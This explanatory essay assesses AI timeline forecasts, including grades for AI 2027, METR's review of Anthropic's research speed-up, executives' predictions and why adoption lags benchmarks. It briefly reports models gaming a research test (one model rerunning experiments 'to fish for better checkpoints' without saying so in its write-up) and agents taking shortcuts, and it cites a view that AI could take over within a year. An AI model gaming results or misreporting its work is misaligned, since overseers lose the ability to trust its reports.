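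Many readers took the title "AI 2027" to mean that the authors expected AGI in 2027. In November 2025 the authors wrote in an added note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028.

Writing a scenario one period at a time also tends to produce early dates, because the writer picks the most likely next event at each point, and that is rarely a long, unexplained delay. Suppose progress takes four steps, each of which most likely takes six months but sometimes takes far longer, so that the average is twelve. Adding up the most likely times gives two years, but the average total is four years, and for a typical lopsided distribution the most likely total is about three and a half. AI 2027 may have avoided most of this error, since its authors thought 2027 was close to their most likely year, but the error is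 still a good reason to add time to any scenario written this way.

### How the authors graded it

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. It expresses each result as a pace, where 1x means progress was on schedule and 0.5x means it was half as fast. Overall, it estimates that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

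| Measure | What the scenario predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computing power | Fast growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much bigger than GPT-4.5's |
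| Speed-up of AI research thanks to AI | A steady rise | Far behind |

The last row was the worst miss, at about 17% of the predicted pace by the authors' estimate, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. By the end of 2025, they thought AI was helping about as much as they had originally believed it was at the start. This miss matters more than a valuation that arrived four months late, because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research.

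The time horizon forecast could count as a hit or a miss, depending on which curve is used. A graph published with AI 2027 contained an error that made its curve rise faster than the authors intended. METR's measurements ran at 1.04x the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66x the pace of the curve on the graph. The authors are right that the first comparison is a better test of their model, but anyone who planned around the graph was using the wrong curve.

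The overall figure is 58% to 66% when averaged by category and 75% when averaged across individual predictions, though the authors consider the second a worse indicator. In July 2026 they revised the overall figure to about 75% as more data came in, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of that increase may come from a change in method, since by August they had stopped counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss.

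*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, put reality about one month behind the scenario. The predictions it checked were for about five months after the scenario's publication, so progress that should have taken five months was taking about six, a pace of about 83%. The two assessments are therefore closer than they look, although a one-month lag sounds more favourable.

The scenario's non-numerical predictions for 2025 did well. AI 2027 correctly described assistants that could order a takeaway but struggled to find users, and coding agents that quietly changed programmers' work. The section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", was also close, but the one for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was not. It had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving them enormous computing power, which the authors admit they would probably have heard about if it had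 happened. They were about right that Chinese models would trail the best American ones by six months (they put the real gap at seven). Their biggest numerical error by August was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

Revenue has since gone well past the scenario. According to Todd, AI 2027 put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

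### Later, then earlier

The AI 2027 authors moved their forecasts later during 2025. By November, Kokotajlo was giving his AGI date as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though." Lifland's median forecast for a fully automated programmer was 2030 when the scenario was published. By January 2026, his median was early 2032, for a slightly easier milestone. Progress was running behind the scenario, and a new version of the authors' model, released in December 2025, assumed that AI would help researchers less before it could fully automate programming.

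In 2026 the dates came back. These are their medians for Automated Coder:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mostly from faster growth in time horizons, though Kokotajlo and colleagues also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. In August, Kokotajlo used the grading as a forecasting method. If events kept moving at 75% of the scenario's pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027; at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Both dates were close to those from the group's other methods, so Kokotajlo moved the forecast one month earlier and became a little more confident.

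The model behind *AI 2027* produced a date of December 2028 for its coding milestone, but Lifland kept a personal median of 2030 to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. In August 2026, Lifland was glad to have done so and again made an allowance, though a smaller one. The medians alone don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In the chart that Lifland and colleagues published that month, Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

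The table is only weak evidence that the authors keep reacting too slowly. If forecasters use their evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision, and these forecasts moved the same way in April, August and November. But three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The November revision was the largest, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

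The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounds this to "around twice" and wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. The tests cover only well-specified tasks and are close to saturation, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to messier work.

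METR guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It is confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

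Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That would be one of the most important findings in the report, but Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks.

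METR was also open about its own weaknesses. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

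### A result that the model had almost ruled out

If AI causes 80% of a speed-up from 1x to 1.9x, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7x. Lifland and colleagues worked from that figure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November below 4%. The 1.7x figure is also about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in February this was the measure on which reality lagged furthest behind the scenario.

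When a measurement contradicts a model this badly, either could be wrong. Raising a 4% chance to even odds takes evidence that is 24 times as likely to appear if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. METR's public numbers probably aren't that strong by themselves, given how much they vary with the analysis. The redacted evidence might be strong enough, and METR's staff saw it, but everyone else has to take their word for it. The alternative is to stop trusting the 4%, which is mostly what Lifland and colleagues did. They looked for errors in their model but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

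They also tried several simpler methods for dating AI that could replace a company's whole research staff:

- Research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027 if it keeps improving at the recent rate.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work is automated give late 2027.
- Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028.
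- The full model gives February 2027 if one keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate.

The last date is the most dramatic and probably the least reliable, because it depends on treating a very uncertain estimate as a fact. When the authors also required the simulations to show only a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later again. They expect such AI in 2027, and they now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every kind of mental work before 2028. They want the industry to pause because they don't think companies are on track to make such systems safe.

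### Who else changed their mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the better-known moderates and often pointed out that AI models can't learn on the job as a new employee does. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he said that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had gone from contest problems to open problems in mathematics.

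Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, went further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports Christiano's view that AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until safety and security are in much better shape. In 2023 he told Patel there was about a 15% chance by 2030 of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun, and a 40% chance by 2040. These forecasts are about different events, so we can't measure the change in his view by subtracting the dates, but it is obviously large.

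Mowshowitz, a blogger who has expected fast progress for years, agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people are going too far. He puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also finds it odd that people were surprised, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, moved the other way. Tadepalli had published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but by 22 November had two doubts about the conclusions people were drawing from them. First, METR studied only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades mostly don't deny that AI could automate its own research. They doubt that it would then quickly master everything else, since many other fields have little data to learn from, and METR's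 report has no evidence on whether it would. Second, METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the faster progress, but if Anthropic's researchers had many more chips for experiments, they would have progressed faster without any help from AI.

Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that builds training environments for AI, has relied on related arguments for longer. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that each major new ability had taken an enormous increase in computing power, and that such increases can't continue for long before they use up too much of the world's money and electricity. He also argued that adding AI researchers isn't enough, because research needs experiments as well as clever researchers. Later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. But he now gives about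 a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert.

Erdil's 2040 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 differ partly because they are dates for different milestones. A company could replace its researchers with AI in 2027 and the world could still need human workers until 2040. The main disagreement is about how quickly AI would go from replacing a company's researchers to replacing human workers generally, and METR's report can't help settle that.

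### What the company leaders said

Company leaders often talk about AI's future, and people remember their boldest remarks, as they did Simon's and Minsky's. The forecasts below are well-known ones from 2024 and 2025 that include a date.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | About right inside Anthropic, wrong for software in general |
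| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write "essentially all" code in 12 months | March 2026 | Wrong for software in general |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI emerges in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Not yet met, a few months left |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | The first agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Right for programming, early for most other work |
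| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that find novel insights will likely arrive in 2026 | End of 2026 | Met, at least in mathematics |
| Elon Musk (xAI), March 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any single human "next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2025 | AGI is probably three to five years away | 2028 to 2030 | Not due |

Amodei made the forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and didn't limit it to Anthropic. In October 2025 he said it had come true at Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. It hadn't come true everywhere. In April 2025, Google's chief executive said that well over 30% of the company's code involved AI suggestions that people had accepted.

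Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was roughly right about his own company, but it changed engineers' work less than the figure suggests. In September 2025, the month the forecast fell due, Anthropic surveyed 30 of its heaviest users of Claude Code, and their median answer was that AI made them 1.25 times as fast. Even when AI writes 90% of the code, engineers still have to decide what to build and find out why it doesn't work. Someone who took the forecast to mean that nine in ten programmers would lose their jobs would have been badly wrong.

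Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is more demanding. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work by itself for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. Amodei wrote that this "could" come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Five months later, the company told the US government that it "expected" powerful AI by early 2027, a much stronger claim. AI has met part of the description by proving unsolved theorems. But it can't yet make highly significant contributions to training its own successor without help, so it still falls well short of the system Amodei described. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a forecast at all, but said it would have been better if the forecast had been more precise and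 had included earlier milestones to check.

Altman's forecasts have been fairly accurate, partly because he worded them cautiously. OpenAI released a general-purpose agent in July 2025 which, like its rivals, struggled to attract many users, but coding agents did change what companies produced. Altman also said in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is March 2030 and three thousand is December 2032, so nobody can judge that forecast for some time.

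Musk has the worst record of the four. In 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans in under five years. In 2024 he expected it to be smarter than any single human in 2025, and in January 2026 he moved that date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

Hassabis has been the most cautious about AGI, and none of those dates has arrived, but a smaller forecast of his has come due. In January 2025 he hoped that drugs designed with AI at DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, would be in clinical trials by the end of the year. A year later the target was the end of 2026. Drug trials need laboratory work and regulators' approval, which better models don't speed up much.

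### Six months or eighteen

Todd suggests adjusting the timelines company leaders give. He thinks anyone who assumed that things promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well over the past year and a half.

Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and by his own account Anthropic had reached that level within seven. For software in general, no public figure shows AI at 90% by September 2026, 18 months after his forecast. Altman's forecast about novel insights needed no correction. Hassabis's drug trials were due in 11 months and will have taken at least 23 if they meet the new target, about twice as long. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's success with open mathematical problems. Todd reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

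The rule is less useful for longer forecasts. If "six months" means six to 18 months, one could read the rule as multiplying every wait by one to three. Anthropic forecast in March 2025 that powerful AI would arrive in 21 to 24 months, so the rule would put its arrival between now and early 2031. That range is sensible, but it is nearly as wide as the forecasts of people outside AI companies. Musk's 2020 forecast wouldn't count as wrong until 2035. The rule also comes from a period when AI progressed faster than almost everybody expected, and it would have worked less well in a slow one.

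### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

Critics usually distrust these forecasts because the forecasters are selling something. Some are also partly plans, since Amodei can decide how much of Anthropic's code its engineers leave to Claude.

Still, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that insiders' views deserve some weight. If nobody at the AI companies believed that AI could automate programming by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to doubt that it will happen. Some of them do believe it, so their belief must count at least slightly in favour, though plenty of researchers at the companies expect it to take longer.

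Events in 2026 support this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5. Although Anthropic sells AI and Greenblatt is an independent expert, Anthropic's estimate was closer to METR's figure.

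Insiders' numbers can still be poor evidence when nobody explains where they come from. When Anthropic reported that its staff felt four times as productive with its Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. It suggested that Anthropic should say so if the company didn't take the survey seriously. Staff now informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the tenfold figure that METR's findings seem to require, but the same questions apply to the staff's estimate.

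Commercial interest doesn't always lead a company to make higher claims, either. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI "dramatically" speeding up progress, defined roughly as twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

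METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 (the document a US company files before selling shares to the public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

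In this case investors and the public would have learned more from a bolder claim. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about it. A wrong forecast on a podcast has no consequences for a leader, but a company that reports crossing its own safety threshold invites questions about what it will do next. So it makes sense to discount leaders' forecasts about the distant future and, when they describe their own company's present position, to ask which answer would be more convenient for them.

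## From what AI can do to what it changes

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, but they were right that the economy as a whole would hardly have changed by now. Turning a high score into a change in how people live takes a lot of work, and AI companies do only some of it.

Suppose an insurer wants AI to settle claims for damaged cars. A model that does well on a test of such claims must also be reliable enough that staff don't have to redo every decision. Real claims come with missing photographs and contradictory stories that a test would leave out. Somebody has to connect the model to the insurer's records and payment system. Managers have to decide what the claims staff now do, and who is responsible for a wrong refusal. A regulator may insist that a person review refusals. And if drivers are to get their cars back sooner, the garages need more mechanics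 and space. Some of this can happen at the same time, so the total time depends more on the slowest step than on the average one.

Even realistic tests leave much of this out. *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, a post on the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a test that OpenAI released in 2025. Experts in fields from finance to retail, with an average of 14 years' experience, designed tasks that take four to seven hours. AI models and other experts did the tasks, and a third group graded the results without knowing which came from AI.

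The best model matched or beat the experts on nearly half of the tasks. But whoever wrote each task had already decided what was needed and gathered the files, which is often the harder part of office work.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of its solutions was usable without changes. Today's models are far better, but there is still a gap between passing a test and being usable, and a test score can't show how big it is.

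### How small errors add up

Longer jobs give an AI more chances to make a mistake. If a job has 20 steps, the AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job, the chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

| Steps in the job | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

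The table assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them. If the AI corrects four out of five of its own mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the 20-step job succeeds 82% of the time. A modest gain in self-correction can therefore turn a useless agent into a useful one suddenly. But raising the success rate from 82% to 98% requires cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, and many employers won't leave work unchecked until the success rate is that high.

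### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, includes figures on how well its agents do its researchers' work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the kind of work, and between August and mid-October the rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

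OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. They could have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would make the trend overstate progress, or become more willing to delegate harder tasks, which would make it understate progress.

These success rates lead to very different time savings. Suppose that checking an agent's work takes a fifth as long as doing the task, and that the researcher does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails. At 25% success, delegating saves only 5% of the researcher's time. At 46% it saves 26%, and at 79% it saves 59%. The real savings are probably higher, because a failed attempt is often partly useful. If checking takes half as long as the task, delegating at 46% success loses time.

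OpenAI's researchers think the agents are worth having. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers still complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. When OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited them to people, but they said the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

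### Are the charts wrong by a factor of 33?

Ramez Naam, who made the earlier comparison of test and office horizons, is not a habitual pessimist about technology. The introduction to his *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) credits him with predicting the boom in solar power and batteries long before most people understood it. At 80% success, Naam found that test horizons were 33 times as long as office horizons for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. These ratios rise to 111 and 114 when the forecast comes from the original *AI 2027* scenario. When Naam uses the best model anywhere on 1 September instead of matching model with model, the tests imply a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's office horizon and so puts the latter at about 12 minutes.

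Twelve minutes sounds absurdly short next to agents that finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, but the two are compatible. One can draw METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the bands:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
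| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace of METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Naam's claim that the gap is growing therefore depends a good deal on the choice of 80%. The 80% figures are also less certain, because they extend the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table. But an employer who wants to stop checking the work needs at least 80% reliability, so Naam's threshold matters more for deployment.

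Naam lists three objections from critics. One concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Naam uses to estimate horizons for new models. Epoch AI finds that the best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If horizons double every four months, they take about 20 months to grow by a factor of 33, which corresponds to about 24 points on the index. The uncertainty in individual scores is only a few points, so noise in the index can't explain the gap.

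Converting the index into hours is riskier. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos in May, which at four months per doubling would have become about six hours by September, not 26.7. Six hours is 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the objection rules out the ratio of 133 but leaves one close to 33. ErnestScribbler calculated that METR's own figures could also be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which in the most favourable case would reduce the 33 to 14.

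Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That can't affect a comparison between OpenAI's models on tests and the same models in OpenAI's offices. The results might differ in Anthropic's offices, but a factor of 33 would correspond to a lead of about 20 months, and the public models show no such lead. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) puts OpenAI's best model slightly ahead of Anthropic's on a set of 45 AI research problems. Unreleased models are harder to judge. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that by August Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% six months before. But "leading" means doing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

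The objection about impossible tasks is the best of the three. Researchers sometimes assign tasks that nobody could finish, because the data are broken or the idea doesn't work, whereas test designers try to remove such tasks. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the implied 80% horizon on the rest would be about 44 minutes instead of 16, and a ratio of 33 would fall to about 12. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share. People fail at METR's tasks too, and ErnestScribbler finds that counting their failures would lengthen METR's horizons by 28% to 47%, which widens the gap again.

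A ten- to thirtyfold gap at 80% success seems to remain after all this. If that gap holds steady, at four months per doubling, unsupervised office work would lag the tests by 13 to 20 months.

### Can AI invent a training method?

OpenAI's figures cover tasks that a researcher has already thought of. Epoch AI tested whether models can do a whole research project, from the idea to the result (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose a recent paper that introduced a way of training an AI on its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper, were given 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Each had to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one.

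Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by reusing older methods. Its method also slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither write-up made this clear, so the researchers had to check everything themselves. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, checking took more work where the success rate was lowest.

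Two newer models had probably learned about the paper in training but still fell short of its result. This suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. However, the test covered only one innovation, and Owen and Bye expect that the models of a year ago would have done much worse.

Other tests support the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents tackled the central question of each of two unpublished papers, and contrasts such questions with tasks where success is easy to verify. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors, who served as judges, rejected both results. RSI Bench sets 0 as a working baseline and 100 as a theoretical best that may be out of reach. GPT-6.2 Astra averages 29.7 on it, and no model averages more than 6.2 on problems about pre-training, the first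 and most expensive stage of building a model. Yi and Gosai report that agents stop early, test the wrong ideas and take shortcuts.

This pattern arises because companies improve models by rewarding them for success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that this is much harder when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when someone chooses a new research direction. Many jobs outside AI laboratories have the same difficulty.

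### Why factories waited for electricity

Even technology that works can take decades to raise productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David looked to the history of electric power for an explanation of why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened a generating station in New York in 1882. By 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories, and their share didn't reach half until around 1920.

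A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which drove each machine through long overhead shafts and belts. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and buildings were tall and narrow to keep the shafts short. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The larger gain came when engineers gave every machine its own small motor. This allowed lightly built, single-storey factories with machines arranged in the order of the work, and one broken belt no longer stopped the whole floor.

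But this required a new building, and owners whose old buildings were still sound had little reason to replace them. Architects, engineers and foremen also had to work out the new layout. American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to electric motors.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why measured productivity may fall before it rises. Suppose a firm where 100 people make 100 units a day moves ten of them to redesigning the work around AI, so output drops to 90. Statisticians don't count the better way of working that the ten are developing as output, so measured productivity falls by 10%. Later all 100 return to production and make 120 units a day. Measured productivity is now 20% above where it started, but this overstates the gain because statisticians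 don't count the redesign that made it possible as an investment. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the missing investment associated with computers and software would have raised the level of American productivity in 2017 by about 16%. The J-curve is limited as a guide to AI because, during the initial fall in measured productivity, a technology that is about to pay off looks the same as one that never will.

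### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, based a general view of AI on this kind of history. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products people make with them, and the adoption of those products, which happens only as fast as people and organisations change their habits. They argue that adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous.

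One example is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but when researchers tested it on a hospital's patients, it missed two thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so high scores came partly from doctors who had already recognized the illness.

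Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their minds this year. In a recent note on Anthropic's figures for work led by Claude, Narayanan argues that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. A year ago, people expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have now reached that point, and in Narayanan's account they ship somewhat faster, still need engineers, and have not clearly made better software for users. He expects AI to take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people the hard-to-define work in between. People would remain a bottleneck, which Narayanan welcomes because it keeps them in control. Kapoor called METR's more open-ended November tests a welcome change and was not surprised that the models did badly on them.

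Narayanan also worries that individual scientists can become more productive while science as a whole slows down, and that their ideas may grow more alike if everyone uses the same few models. A company could spend years mistaking immediately visible productivity gains for real progress, which becomes clear only in hindsight.

The opposing view is that AI, unlike the dynamo, can speed up its own adoption. It can operate software through the same screens people use, write the code that connects it to old systems, and teach its users by talking to them. A company founded around AI has no old systems to replace, just as new factories had no old shafts and so were the easiest places to give each machine its own motor. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the strongest form of this belief, in which superintelligence transforms the world very soon after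 it arrives, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into ten years.

AI that writes good code makes integration cheaper. It helps less with regulation, legal liability or the time a drug takes to work in a patient. The two sides disagree most about the work between tasks. If AI learns the judgement it now lacks, Narayanan's bottleneck becomes optional, and firms that keep people doing that work will have to compete with firms that don't. Earlier lags are a poor guide here, because they all came from technologies that needed people to install them and work out what they were for.

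### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have gone through nearly all of these stages. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, predicted that they would provide most Lyft rides within five years, but by 2021 they provided almost none.

Part of the delay was in capability. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 but didn't open a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix until 2020. Cars could handle ordinary roads long before that, but not the rare events that kill people. Proving safety is also slow. American drivers cause about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND researchers calculated in 2016 that a company's cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. Better software doesn't speed up this testing unless regulators accept evidence from simulations or less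 serious crashes.

Trust is easy to lose in the meantime. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service a year later.

Waymo has since grown quickly, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 by February 2026, doubling every seven months. By its own analysis, its cars have about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. But by September 2025 they had driven only 127 million miles without a human driver, about as far as Americans drive in 20 minutes. Zimmer was right about the direction, unlike anyone who dismissed driverless cars in 2021, but the effect on traffic deaths or drivers' jobs across the country is still too small to see.

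### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in 2016, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

The ten years have now passed. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* magazine that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. This happened even though regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, some of which had beaten radiologists on tests years earlier.

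Each product usually looks for one kind of problem in one kind of scan, and often does worse on another hospital's machines. Insurers and regulators have mostly wanted a doctor to sign the report. Reading scans also takes up only part of radiologists' time, 36% in one study that Mousa cites, with the rest going to patients, colleagues and supervision. If AI did all the reading and needed no checking, each radiologist could do at most 56% more work (1 ÷ 0.64). When scans get faster and cheaper, doctors also order more of them.

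Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is fair but incomplete. A student who took his advice in 2016 would have missed a decade of rising pay. The mistake was mainly about what the job consists of, so a more accurate forecast about image analysis would not have corrected it.

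### AI in the economic statistics

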